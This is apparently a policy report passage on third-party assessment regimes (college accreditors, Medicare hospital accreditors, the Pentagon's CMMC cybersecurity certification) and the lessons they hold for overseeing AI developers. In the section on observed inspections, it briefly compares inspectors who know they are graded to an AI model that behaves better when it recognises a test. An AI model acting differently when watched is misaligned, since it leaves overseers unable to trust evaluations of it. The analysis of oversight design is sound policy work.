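Accreditors also have their own reasons to delay terminating a college's accreditation. One told GAO that policymakers generally think accreditors terminate too few schools, but that people in the affected region may be furious when a school loses its accreditation. Veterans Education Success' *Title IV Accreditation* (2026) explains that most of the pressure is against termination, because a threatened college's owners, staff and local politicians will fight hard to save it, while the cost of keeping it open is spread among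 millions of taxpayers and students. The college may also sue the accreditor, which loses the college's dues if it closes.

This reluctance can make a severe penalty deter less than a mild one. Suppose access to aid is worth $30 million to a college, and meeting the standards would cost $3 million. If accreditors terminate only 2% of failing colleges, a failing college loses $600,000 on average, so it saves money by not improving. If accreditors instead imposed a $6 million penalty on 60% of failing colleges, the average loss would be $3.6 million, and improving would be cheaper.

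Accreditors have milder sanctions, but a college on probation can still collect all its federal aid. The Education Department also has intermediate penalties, such as limiting aid or requiring a financial guarantee. The collapse of Corinthian Colleges shows that even a payment delay can destroy a company that is short of cash. Officials would hesitate to use even an intermediate penalty if a weak college might not survive it.

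Another option is to narrow the penalty. In 2025 Congress passed a law that cuts off federal loans to individual degree programmes whose graduates earn too little, while the rest of the college keeps its access. Under an AI contract condition, the government could similarly, for example, suspend one model from federal use before excluding its developer altogether.

The same problem arises with accreditors. When the department removed ACICS in 2016, it put 245 institutions at risk, including any that were teaching their students well. An overseer that expects this much disruption may tolerate a bad assessor for longer than it should.

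### Capture by member colleges

Veterans Education Success blames weak enforcement mainly on regulatory capture. It describes accreditors as clubs that their dues-paying members fund and govern. Until 1992, some were formally part of college lobbying associations. Congress banned those arrangements, but college executives could still sit on accreditors' boards as individuals. The group argues that accreditors controlled this way write vague standards that almost any college can claim to meet.

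The ACICS case fits the view that accreditors are lenient because colleges control them, but GAO's figures fit it only partly. If that control were the whole explanation, accreditors should have been as lenient about finances as about teaching, but in fiscal year 2012, 16 terminations cited financial problems and only eight cited academic quality. Accreditors said finances were easier to judge because academic quality has few accepted measures. Even students may not know for years whether a degree was worth the money.

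Both explanations are probably partly right. Vague standards suit the member colleges, and the lack of good measures makes those standards easier to defend. AI assessors similarly lack good measures of alignment.

Control by members also has some benefits. Peer reviewers understand how colleges work, and GAO's *Expert Views of U.S. Accreditation* (2017) reports that many experts considered the system's structure a strength. Excluding reviewers with ties to colleges would not help if nobody else knew enough to do the job.

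Capture can also make standards too strict. Programmatic accreditors approve individual courses of study, such as nursing or law, and some have close links to professional trade groups. Blake (2026), in *New Rule Changes the Future of Programmatic Accreditation*, reports that policy experts largely agree the trade groups have too much influence over certain accreditors, which makes degrees longer and more expensive. A profession may gain from strict standards that make it harder for new people to enter, so its influence can have the opposite effect from that of colleges, which gain from easy approval.

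### Would competition help?

In the Trump administration's view, by contrast, accreditors have grown complacent and expensive because colleges have had no alternative to them. Nicholas Kent, the Education Department's chief higher education official, said accreditors had acted "as a cartel to protect their interests" (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*).

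New accreditors find it hard to enter the field. Since 1999, the U.S. Department of Education has recognised only four new accreditors whose approval can qualify a college for federal student aid. A new accreditor waits four to five years for recognition, according to the department's *Regulatory Guidance Relating to the Criteria and Process for Initial Recognition*. Because the department controls recognition, government rules have protected the existing accreditors at least as much as any agreement among them has.

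Having more accreditors could make reviews cheaper for colleges and make it easier to try new kinds of courses. It is less likely to improve teaching, because a college gets the same access to aid whichever accreditor approves it. Veterans Education Success argues that colleges will therefore choose the most lenient accreditor, and that accreditors will lower their standards to attract colleges.

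The group compares accreditors to the bank supervisors of the 2000s. Countrywide Financial, then the largest US mortgage lender, moved in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, reportedly because it was the most lenient federal supervisor. Fees from the lenders it supervised funded that office. Countrywide collapsed less than a year later, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. Many lenders under other supervisors also failed, so leniency at one office was only part of the cause. Countrywide's move is better evidence that companies will choose a lenient supervisor when they can.

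Accreditors seem to differ in strictness. Two that GAO studied had sanctioned fewer than 2% of their schools, while another had sanctioned 41%. Differences between the schools may explain some of this gap, but a college looking for a lenient accreditor would have a choice of accreditors.

The one test of easier switching was inconclusive. In July 2020 the department stopped tying accreditors to particular regions of the country (U.S. Department of Education, 2026). When it planned the change in 2019, it expected that colleges with poor results might find "more lenient" accreditors, while strong colleges might expand. In its 2026 proposal, the department acknowledged that few colleges had switched and that it couldn't separate the reform's effects from those of other events in those years. The department had also imposed a moratorium on switching, which it lifted after Trump's 2025 order,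 so the low number doesn't show that colleges lack interest in changing accreditors.

Competition among accreditors might work better if a strict accreditor's approval were worth more than a lenient one's. Veterans Education Success thinks this is already true of many programmatic accreditors. Colleges usually don't need their approval to get federal aid, so they pay for it mainly for its good reputation. The government could create a similar incentive by giving longer approvals or less paperwork to colleges whose accreditors had a good record on student outcomes. Plans for competing private regulators of AI would need a similar incentive, or developers would have the same reason as colleges to choose the most lenient regulator.

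### The 2025 order and the 2026 rule

Trump signed an executive order on accreditation on 23 April 2025. It told the Education Department to recognise more accreditors, make it easier for colleges to switch between them, and act against those whose diversity requirements the administration considered unlawful. The department later awarded nearly $15 million to support new accreditors and colleges that wanted to switch.

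A committee of higher education representatives and government officials negotiated draft regulations in spring 2026 and reached consensus on 21 May (American Council on Education, *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation*, 2026). The department published its proposal in August and received more than 7,000 comments. It released the final rule on 29 October with what it called "no substantive changes" (Spitalniak, *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, 2026). The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027, though accreditors can opt in from 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Adds Reviews of Campus Academic Freedom and Intellectual Diversity Policies*, 2026).

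Parts of the proposal dealt with capture. An accreditor would have to be independent of any related trade association and set its dues without that association's review. The people who write its standards could not vote on which colleges meet them. The accreditor would also have to give more weight to completion rates, graduates' earnings and other outcomes. But colleges would still choose their accreditor and pay its fees. Accreditors would also have to minimise unnecessary compliance costs, which could save colleges money on paperwork, but a lenient accreditor could use this requirement to justify its leniency.

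A new accreditor used to need at least two years of activity before it could apply for recognition. Under the final rule, it can qualify in other ways, such as having standards, operating procedures and at least one application from a college. The department will therefore have to judge some new accreditors before they have much of a record.

Henderson (2026), in *College Accreditation Rule Finalized*, reports that several states' public universities, including those of Texas, Georgia and North Carolina, plan to move to an accreditor that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, supports. State university systems helped found this accreditor, the Commission for Public Higher Education, in 2025. It may cost less and understand public universities better than the older accreditors. But if most of its income comes from a few state systems, it will find it very hard to punish any of them.

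### Political control through recognition

The rule also requires accreditors to consider colleges' policies on academic freedom and "intellectual diversity", and bars them from enforcing diversity requirements that the administration defines as illegal. Mike Gavin of the Alliance for Higher Education, a nonprofit that opposes government overreach, warned in a statement Blake quoted that the administration would "weaponize" the rule to control colleges. Insight Into Academia's *ED Continues Push to Break Up Accreditation ‘Monopolies’* reports a similar comment on an earlier step in the campaign from Jon Fansmith of the American Council on Education, who said the apparent strategy was to make accreditors agents of the administration's policy.

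Supporters reply that accreditors were already political. The America First Policy Institute's *The New Accreditation Rules Explained* argues that a process run by insiders came to follow elite fashions rather than the public's interests. Accreditors had adopted diversity standards that Congress never asked for. But Veterans Education Success notes that they abandoned those standards almost immediately under political pressure, which suggests that they will adapt to whoever controls recognition.

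Some other objections come from critics who share part of the administration's aims. FIRE campaigns for free expression and has complained that accreditors fail to enforce their standards on it. Its *The good, the bad, and the vague in the new college accreditation rule* says the rule strengthens campus free speech in some places and "invites trouble in others". Samuel Negus, a conservative writer, supports much of the legal reasoning behind the changes, but in *Rewriting the Rules of Accreditation* (2026) he repeats his warning that such reforms "risk setting dangerous precedents" if a future Democratic administration responds in kind.

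The history of ACICS partly supports that worry. The department withdrew the accreditor's recognition under President Obama, restored it under Trump and withdrew it again under President Biden. These changes also had reasons besides politics. A judge had found a real fault in the first decision, and the advisory committee later voted almost unanimously against ACICS. That committee may now be less able to settle such disputes. In September 2026 it deadlocked over whether the American Bar Association's council should remain a recognised accreditor of law schools, then declined to give an opinion, according to Law360's *Ed. Dept. Committee Sidesteps ABA Accreditation Issue*.

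The Higher Education Act gives accreditors some protection. As GAO described the law in 2014, the department may not regulate the content of accreditors' standards or require them to judge colleges in new areas. The department could argue that academic freedom and intellectual diversity belong under the existing area of faculty standards, but opponents have a plausible case that it has exceeded its authority. Even if the rule survives in court, a later administration could replace it through the same process, which took about 18 months for this rule, from executive order to final rule.

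## Hospital accreditation and Medicare payment

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. Hospitals can choose to be assessed by a private accreditor or a state agency, an option that colleges seeking federal student aid don't have. Most choose a private accreditor. Researchers can therefore compare patients' outcomes under the two systems. For years, state inspectors also rechecked a sample of the hospitals that private accreditors had just inspected.

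### Deemed status

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, approves accreditors whose standards meet or exceed its own conditions. A hospital that passes an approved accreditor's inspection gets "deemed status", meaning CMS treats it as meeting the conditions and the state doesn't routinely inspect it. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82% of the 4,272 hospitals in Medicare had deemed status in fiscal year 2021. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit, accredited 2,922 of the hospitals with deemed status, and three smaller accreditors accredited the rest.

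A hospital pays its accreditor, which must inspect it at least every three years. State inspections are publicly funded and usually three to five years apart. State agencies give low priority to the first inspection of a new facility that could use an accreditor instead, so paying for accreditation can get a facility into Medicare sooner.

A hospital that loses its accreditation can ask the state to inspect it and, if it passes, stay in Medicare. An accreditor can therefore fail a hospital without closing it, which college accreditors usually can't do. Hospital accreditors still rarely deny accreditation. In fiscal year 2021 they did so 21 times in 1,186 inspections, or 1.8% of the time. The Joint Commission denied four hospitals in 913 inspections, while its rival DNV denied 13 in 167.

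DNV may be stricter than the Joint Commission, but first inspections also made up a quarter of its work, compared with only 4% of the Joint Commission's. First inspections lead to denial more readily because accreditors must deny any new applicant with a serious deficiency, whereas a hospital that is already accredited can usually correct the problem and keep its accreditation. CMS also found that accreditors sometimes classed serious problems as minor, which lowers the number of denials.

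### Patients' outcomes under each kind of inspection

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) made the most direct comparison in a BMJ paper, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*. They studied 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited and 1,063 relied on state inspection between 2014 and 2017. Using Medicare records for about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over, they compared deaths and readmissions after treatment for 15 common medical conditions and six surgical ones.

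| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions, eight fewer for every 1,000 patients, met the study's threshold for statistical significance. Patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals that used the Joint Commission had no significant advantage in deaths or readmissions over those that used other accreditors.

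This was an observational study, so the researchers could not control which hospitals sought accreditation. Small rural hospitals are more likely to rely on the state, and only a third of those classed as "critical access" hospitals had deemed status in 2021. Statistical adjustment can remove differences that appear in the records, but accredited hospitals might also have more money or better staff in ways that the records don't show. The small advantage in readmissions may therefore have nothing to do with accreditation. Hidden differences could also conceal a real benefit.

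The study also included no uninspected hospitals, so it cannot show whether inspection itself saves lives. It shows only that patients did about equally well whether private or public inspectors reviewed their hospital.

Other studies are more favourable to accreditation. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), written by Joint Commission staff and a university colleague, compared hospitals on 16 measures of whether they gave recommended care. Accredited hospitals scored higher in 2004 and had improved more by 2008. However, hospitals that were already improving may have been more likely to seek accreditation, and the commission had an interest in the result.

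A 2021 systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. But some of the studies that found lower death rates compared hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards to hospitals that complied poorly. Well-run hospitals probably do better at both compliance and care, so these results are weak evidence of what accreditation adds.

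### What state inspectors found when they went back

CMS checked the accreditors' work with "validation surveys." State inspectors visited a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then counted the hospitals where the accreditor had missed a serious deficiency, meaning one that substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care or endangers patients.

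| | Fiscal year 2019 | October 2019 to early March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals revisited | 99 | 40 |
| Hospitals with serious deficiencies | 48 | 19 |
| Hospitals where the accreditor missed at least one | 42 | 18 |
| Misses as a share of all revisits | 42% | 45% |
| Misses as a share of hospitals with serious deficiencies | 88% | 95% |

These are still the latest published figures because CMS suspended the revisits in March 2020 during the pandemic and did none in fiscal year 2021.

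CMS's official miss rate is the lower one, which divides by all revisits. It measures how often a revisit exposed a failure by the accreditor, but it would fall if hospitals improved, even if accreditors got no better at finding problems. The higher rate measures detection better. GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) also looked at the hospitals where state inspectors had found serious deficiencies, and concluded that the Joint Commission had missed most of them. The commission replied that this method was incomplete and did not assess its overall performance. GAO agreed that it had examined only one aspect of the commission's work.

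Accreditors have a stronger objection to the way CMS counts misses. An accreditor that catches five serious deficiencies and misses a sixth gets the same score as one that misses all six. State inspectors revisited five psychiatric hospitals in fiscal year 2020, and the Joint Commission had found some of the same problems as the inspectors at each one, yet its official miss rate was 100%. In the four areas that contributed most to that rate, the commission missed ten of the 16 serious deficiencies the inspectors recorded, or 63%, which is still a poor result.

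Some of the deficiencies counted as misses may have arisen after the accreditor's visit. CMS assumes that any deficiency its inspectors find was already there when the accreditor visited. This is reasonable for a missing fire barrier, but less so for a lapse in record-keeping that could have begun a week before the CMS inspection.

Many of the missed problems also concerned the building, including fire safety. Across the two periods, accreditors missed serious building problems in 27% of hospital revisits and other serious health and safety problems in 25%. Better fire safety may prevent a rare disaster without affecting 30-day death rates. This could help explain why Lam and colleagues found so little difference between the two groups.

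CMS offered a weaker defence, suggesting that small samples may produce higher miss rates. Its example halves the sample but keeps the number of misses at 12, when a random sample half the size should contain about half as many misses. A small sample makes the rate less certain but doesn't systematically raise it. For 42 misses in 99 revisits, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 33% to 52%, which is too high to attribute to chance.

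Revisits were also too rare to deter hospitals much. In fiscal year 2019, accreditors caught every serious deficiency at only about 13% of the hospitals that had any. State inspectors revisited 7% of the hospitals that accreditors had inspected. Even if the state inspectors missed nothing, their visits would raise the chance of catching every serious deficiency at a hospital to only about 19%. Complaints could lead to further inspections.

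Hospitals also seldom lost Medicare payment after inspectors found problems. When state inspectors find a serious deficiency, CMS removes the hospital's deemed status and puts it under state supervision. The hospital returns to its accreditor once it has fixed the problem, and loses Medicare payment only if it fails to do so in time. This penalty is easier to use than withdrawing a college's access to aid, but it often lets a hospital wait for an inspector to find a problem before paying to correct it.

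### Hospitals that kept their seal of approval

In September 2017 Stephanie Armour of the Wall Street Journal reported that about 350 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had violated Medicare's requirements in 2014. More than a third of them had further violations in the next two years, but the commission rarely withdrew accreditation. The commission replied that its purpose was to help hospitals find and correct problems. That aim is sensible for an adviser, but patients may take accreditation as a sign that a hospital is safe now.

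CMS began an investigation after the article appeared and later confirmed that some facilities had kept their accreditation even after CMS removed them from Medicare for failing its requirements. CMS (2026) also found that some accreditors warned facilities before an inspection or let them rule out certain dates. A hospital that knows when inspectors are coming can add staff and tidy its records for the visit.

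CMS had been slow to measure how well accreditors inspected. From 2009 it scored them on tasks such as sending letters on time and keeping a database up to date, and they usually scored above 90%. By 2020 CMS had retired these measures, acknowledging that they were administrative and did not assess the inspections. An overseer of AI assessors could make the same mistake if it judged them on the timeliness and format of their reports.

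### Accreditors that sell advice

Some accreditors also sell consulting to the hospitals they inspect. As consultants, they review a hospital's policies, train its staff and carry out mock surveys, which are rehearsals of the real inspection followed by a written report. This gives them a reason to overlook problems when they inspect a client's hospital, so that their advice appears to have worked. They could also exaggerate problems to sell more advice.

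In 2018 CMS asked for comments on this conflict of interest and received 128, which CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) describes as about evenly divided. Most supporters of consulting were accreditors or facilities that bought their advice. They argued that accreditors understand Medicare's conditions especially well, earn little from consulting, and use internal barriers to separate their advisers from their inspectors. CMS had no policy on these barriers, though many commenters thought it did.

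Opponents of consulting by accreditors, including one accreditor, wanted hospitals to use independent consultants, who can offer similar advice without also deciding whether the hospital passes. The case against accreditors' consulting is based mainly on incentives, since CMS did not publish a comparison of inspection results for clients and non-clients. A randomised trial of pollution auditors provides stronger evidence that pay can affect an assessor's findings.

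Accreditors and hospitals have ties besides consulting. CMS recently found two inspectors who also worked for facilities that their accreditor assessed. One held an administrative post at a rehabilitation facility, and the accreditor had not told CMS. Accreditors' board members are also often senior executives at hospitals those accreditors inspect.

### The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule

CMS (2024) proposed tighter oversight of accreditors in February 2024. Under the proposal, an accreditor could not sell advice to a facility before its first inspection, during the 12 months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint. Since repeat inspections can be three years apart, an accreditor could still sell advice to the same hospital for about two years in every three. Some commenters objected that Congress had let CMS approve accreditation programmes but not regulate accreditors'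 other business.

CMS published the final rule on 16 June 2026, more than two years later, and it takes effect on 16 June 2027. The rule restricts consulting, including the use and timing of mock surveys, and a ban still applies in the months before re-accreditation (CMS, 2026). An accreditor's owners and employees may not take part in inspecting a facility in which they or their immediate family have an interest (CMS, 2026).

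CMS softened one proposal after accreditors complained about paperwork. Accreditors will keep their inspectors' declarations of interests and provide them on request and when applying for approval, rather than sending them all to CMS every year. They will also have to adopt the wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum standard, though hospitals will still choose and pay them. ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), a summary by one of the accreditors, describes several of the requirements as already in place in ACHC's programmes, so the rule may change less in practice than its length suggests.

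The rule also ends the revisits used to calculate the miss rates. State inspectors will instead observe accreditors during their inspections. The American Hospital Association said this change was meant to reduce the burden on providers. It spares hospitals a second full inspection, removes the 60-day gap and lets observers see why an inspector missed something. Accreditors that perform badly will have to publish a plan of correction.

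But inspectors who know they are being graded will probably be more careful than usual, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. An observer also sees only what happens during the accreditor's visit, whereas a second team could search the hospital independently. In 2024 CMS proposed scoring accreditors on both the process and the outcome of their inspections, but the final rule replaces the old miss rate with a process measure alone. CMS may learn more about how inspectors work, but it will lose its best evidence about what they overlook. Keeping even a few surprise revisits would have let CMS check whether good scores under observation meant better inspections.

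### Accreditors move into health-care AI

Hospital accreditors are starting to certify how hospitals use AI. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, to develop guidance and a certification programme. They hoped to bring good practice to more than 80% of US health-care organisations. Their first guidance, published that September, was voluntary, but the National Law Review expected it to inform later accreditation.

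The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in June 2026, a week after CHAI released governance playbooks (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The certification's scope includes governance, data management, bias and monitoring. It does not certify individual AI products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). A certified hospital could still buy a poor diagnostic tool, though good monitoring should help it notice. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

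URAC, which has accredited health-care organisations for 35 years, started its own AI accreditation programme in September 2025. Nearly 30 organisations helped to shape the programme, which has one track for developers and another for users such as hospitals. Shawn Griffin, URAC's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC examines the quality of an organisation's AI programme, not the code in the tool. About ten organisations had signed up by the end of 2025, and more than 20 states had asked about using the accreditation.

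According to Griffin, few organisations seek accreditation unless regulators require it, but regulators hesitate to require something that few organisations have. A spending condition is meant to solve this problem. In the Affordable Care Act, Congress required insurers to be accredited to sell plans on the public exchanges.

A third body, the Consumer Technology Association, publishes a standard for AI that makes health predictions, but developers declare their own compliance and the association doesn't know how many of them use it. The association once tightened a standard for step counters after companies complained that the original was too easy, so industry committees don't always weaken standards. But a stricter test for medical AI might cost companies much more than one for step counters.

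Federal officials objected that a coalition such as CHAI could act as a cartel, with large hospitals and technology companies writing requirements that they already meet but smaller rivals would have to pay to satisfy. Education officials made the same charge against college accreditors. The concern is reasonable for a standard that decides who gets paid, but CHAI does not have that power. Hospitals can ignore the Joint Commission's certificate or choose URAC's, and they do not need Joint Commission accreditation to apply, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. CHAI has also abandoned a plan for a national network of laboratories to test health-care AI, which could have given it much more influence over which products hospitals bought.

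By early December 2026, no Medicare payment appeared to depend on any of these AI certificates. The Joint Commission could add AI requirements to its ordinary accreditation, because accreditors may ask for more than Medicare does. A hospital that found them too expensive could move to another accreditor or to state inspection and still receive Medicare payments. CMS would have to put the requirements into Medicare's conditions to bind every hospital in the programme.

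## Cybersecurity certification for government suppliers

The closest existing equivalent to an AI safety condition on federal contracts is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It requires defence suppliers to show that they protect sensitive information before they can win certain contracts, and it assigns much of the checking to private firms. The Pentagon spent about six years building the programme, then suspended private assessments in July 2026, four months before they were to become widespread. Two other schemes have lasted longer, but FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, checks far fewer products, and Britain's Cyber Essentials requires much less.

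### Why suppliers' own reports failed

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon. Many of them hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government can't make public, such as production data for a weapon. Since 2017 the Pentagon has required companies that hold CUI to apply 110 security requirements written by NIST, the federal standards institute, on matters such as staff training and two-factor login. For years it mostly relied on them to report their own compliance.

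The few outside checks went badly. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects three of the results below. The review of research contractors comes from *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| 2019 audit of nine contractors | Many controls missing, including some of the most basic |
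| 2022 review of ten research contractors | All ten in violation |
| 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers | Hundreds of requirements not met |
| 2022 survey of 300 suppliers | 70% claimed compliance, but only 13% met the minimum |

A careful company can still have a single violation. A supplier with a 99% chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements has only about a one-in-three chance of meeting them all. But the chance that ten such suppliers would each miss at least one requirement is only about 2%, and good suppliers would not miss basic controls. The survey suggests that most companies claiming to comply did not. They had little reason to be more careful, because making the claim took almost no effort and officials seldom tested it.

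After the 2019 audit, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a consistent framework for suppliers' security, and the result was CMMC. For most suppliers, CMMC kept the existing security requirements and added a way to check whether they had met them.

### Three levels of checking

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the version of CMMC that the Pentagon finalized in 2024. The official running each purchase chooses the required CMMC level based on the information the supplier will handle.

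| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public details of a contract | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The supplier or, for defence-related CUI, a private firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI for critical programmes | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years |

A company must have at least the required level by the time the Pentagon awards the contract. Suppliers at Levels 2 and 3 must also affirm every year that they still comply.

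A public body sets the standard, and anyone can read its requirements for free, but private organisations check compliance. A supplier hires an assessment firm, which examines its policies and technical records, interviews staff, tests selected controls and issues the certificate. Another private organisation, the Cyber AB, authorises the firms, publishes their code of conduct and hears appeals. It does this under a contract for which the Pentagon pays nothing. A subsidiary of the Cyber AB also trained and certified the individual assessors, but in December 2025 it announced the transfer of that work to ISACA, a professional association.

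Some of the rules for assessors are stricter than those for the accreditors of colleges and hospitals. Before an assessment firm can start work, government inspectors check its systems against the same 110 requirements. The 2024 regulation also bars assessors from judging a company they helped prepare within the previous three years. Medicare's new rule still lets accreditors sell advice at certain times to the hospitals they inspect.

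The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. From 10 November 2025, solicitations could require it, but suppliers could generally meet the requirement by assessing themselves. Private assessments for Level 2 would follow in November 2026, and government assessments for Level 3 in November 2027. By November 2028, the programme would cover every relevant contract.

### How industry narrowed the scheme

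The first version was much broader and would have sent outside assessors to most suppliers before they could bid. Suppliers and some agencies objected to the bureaucracy, and the Pentagon received 850 public comments. Frank Kendall, who later became secretary of the Air Force, wrote that private firms would decide who was qualified to bid, which he considered the government's job. According to Schoemaker, the revised plan cut the number of suppliers that needed an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

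The critics had a reasonable case for much of this. A company that mows the lawn at an air base has little sensitive information to protect. Pentagon estimates put the annual cost of a self-assessment at about $14,300 and of an outside assessment and certificate at about $37,000. For the 80,000 or so companies in the middle group, the difference came to $1.8 billion a year, so sparing the other 143,000 an audit saved a great deal of money. The cut also left the 110 requirements unchanged. Industry won only a reduction in checking, which lowers p, the chance of detection and punishment in the model of a supplier's choice.

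### Too few assessors

In January 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) published an audit of how the Cyber AB and two Pentagon offices had authorised the assessment firms. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) covered 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023. Firms had to meet 12 requirements, ten of which the Cyber AB was responsible for checking. The auditors concluded that the Pentagon had not implemented the process effectively. Two of the 11 firms had won authorisation without a signed code of conduct, ExecutiveGov reported. The auditors also found unverified professional certificates and firms that may have had no quality-control lead on staff.

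DoD OIG recommended that the Cyber AB check within 30 days whether each firm employed the assessors it had named, and revoke the firm's authorisation if it couldn't confirm this. It also recommended a formal process for renewing authorisations. These were failures in the paperwork for authorising firms, and they don't show that any firm passed a supplier it should have failed. But CMMC had no equivalent of Medicare's old revisits to hospitals, so nobody was collecting the evidence needed to tell whether that had happened.

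There were also far too few assessors. By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorised 92 firms, and the country had 633 certified assessors. If 78,085 suppliers need a certificate every three years, assessors must complete about 26,000 assessments a year, or 283 per firm, which is more than one every working day. Even if one person could do an assessment alone, each assessor would have to finish 41 a year. The phases would have spread out the demand, but the firms would still have had to grow very quickly. In May, Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that experts thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

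When assessors are in short supply, they have no need to attract suppliers by being lenient, which is the usual worry about assessor shopping. They can raise their fees instead, and they may hurry the work. Suppliers that can't get an appointment lose contracts regardless of how secure they are.

Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not assessed this risk in writing because it was outside the department's control. They expected to manage it with waivers, which senior officials could grant under a January 2025 memo. GAO warned that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme. Under a waiver, a supplier promises to comply but nobody checks, as was the case before CMMC.

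GAO also noted that CMMC still uses the previous version of NIST's requirements, although NIST published a new one in May 2024. The organisations that train assessors said an update could take them up to a year. An AI standard that relied on many trained assessors would face the same delay, and AI models change much faster than office networks do.

### What a certificate costs a small supplier

Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, and most of the opposition to CMMC concerned them. The Pentagon estimated that a first Level 2 assessment by a private firm, with the required affirmation, would cost a small company about $102,000. Of this, $31,000 would go to the assessor and the rest would cover staff time and document preparation.

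The estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because companies that handle CUI have been required to meet them since 2017. A supplier that never did may have to buy new systems and hire security staff. The Small Business Administration (SBA) puts the total at up to about $594,000 per company. SBA (2026) counted more than 100,000 affected small businesses, and SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gave a combined cost of over $7 billion. If the two figures cover the same companies, the average is about $70,000, far below the most quoted figure of $594,000.

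A machine shop that earns a 10% profit on $2 million a year in defence work makes $600,000 over the three years that a certificate lasts. A $102,000 assessment would be painful but worth paying for, while a $594,000 bill would leave the shop with $6,000. At that price, a shop half the size would give up defence work.

CSIS noted that some critics blame CMMC for the whole cost of compliance, though most of it may be for security that suppliers had already agreed to provide. High cost estimates are therefore also evidence that self-attestation had failed. This argument doesn't apply to a company seeking its first defence contract, which has broken no promise and must pay before it has earned anything from defence work. The Pentagon declined to state that it would reimburse the cost of reassessments. Suppliers with fixed-price contracts have to recover such costs through later bids, which is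 easier for a company that already has defence customers.

Large contractors added to the burden by demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors that did not handle CUI, in case they had to handle it later. Some Pentagon offices also began asking for private assessments before the official date. The same could happen with an AI standard, since a contractor unsure which suppliers need a certificate will find it safest to demand one from all of them.

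### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second and all later phases of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, and ordered officials to remove private assessments from open solicitations. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said this was because the costs were driving small businesses away and there were too few assessors to do the work by November, according to the official announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026).

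Industry had campaigned for this. The law firm PilieroMazza, which represents contractors, was among the partners that worked with the SBA's Office of Advocacy to persuade the Pentagon. In March the office had met small businesses to ask what certification had cost them and how to reduce the burden. Collecting such evidence is the office's job, but it left the government with fresh evidence on costs and very little on how much data theft the assessments might prevent. The task force reviewing the programme includes officials from the SBA, the White House and the Pentagon.

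By September the Pentagon had more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Davies said that over half of them favoured the pause, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Most respondents to such requests have money at stake, so this is a poor measure of whether the pause was wise. The assessors, who also have money at stake, asked how the Pentagon would now prove that suppliers were following the rules. The Cyber AB called its market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy". In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard.

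Davies also objected that a certificate lasts three years but describes a company's security only on the day of the assessment. Another objection was that CMMC protects data but not the machines that run a factory, which an attacker could stop without stealing anything. Both criticisms are fair, but the temporary replacement, self-assessment with some government checks, has the same weaknesses and is easier to fake. According to ExecutiveGov, a compliance company's survey found in October 2025 that 69% of contractors claimed to comply on the basis of self-assessment, while 30% had been through an outside check.

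The task force had 60 days to report. In late October, two weeks before private assessments had been due to start, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's problems.

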